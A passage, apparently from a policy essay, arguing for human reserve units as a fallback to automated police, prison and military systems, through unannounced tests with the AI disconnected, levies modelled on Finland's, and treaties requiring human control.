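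A legal minimum would transfer too, but only if legislators measured the right thing. A law requiring 2,000 reserve officers could be met with officers who had not made an arrest in ten years. A better law would require the reserve to take over a randomly chosen prison or police district several times a year, without notice and with the automated system disconnected. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) recommends something similar for companies. It calls a fallback "fictional" if the manual process has closed or decayed, regardless of the company's records, and it treats human oversight as a real safeguard only if the people are on staff, competent without the AI and regularly tested. Such tests would be disruptive and occasionally dangerous, so a government would be tempted to announce them in advance or to test only the easiest sites.

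Finland's levy on energy could also be a model. A 1 percent charge on spending equal to the Pentagon's 2027 drone request would raise $536 million a year. A percentage would keep up with inflation, unlike the fixed amounts Finland used. But the income would collapse after a one-time purchase like the one Hegseth wants, and it could fall as machines became cheaper, even as the country relied on them more. A yearly charge on each machine in service would better track that reliance, though legislators would still need to review it regularly.

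Commitments to other countries helped to preserve Belgian and Dutch minehunting, and a similar commitment might help human units. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries might benefit from insisting that their adversaries keep human control over military systems. A treaty requiring this would reduce the fear of falling behind, which is the strongest pressure on armies to automate. However, it would protect the people who command the machines more directly than it would protect any reserve of human units, and inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. They could count soldiers more easily than they could examine software, but a count would not show whether a unit could still fight.

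The threat from Russia, a neighbor with a history of invasion, best explains why Finland kept its reserve. It would be hard to make the public take the risk of a software fault as seriously, and the company that supplies the automated force has a strong incentive to play that risk down. Regular tests with the machines switched off might be the closest substitute, because they would show the public the effects of a failure while there was still time to hire and train people.
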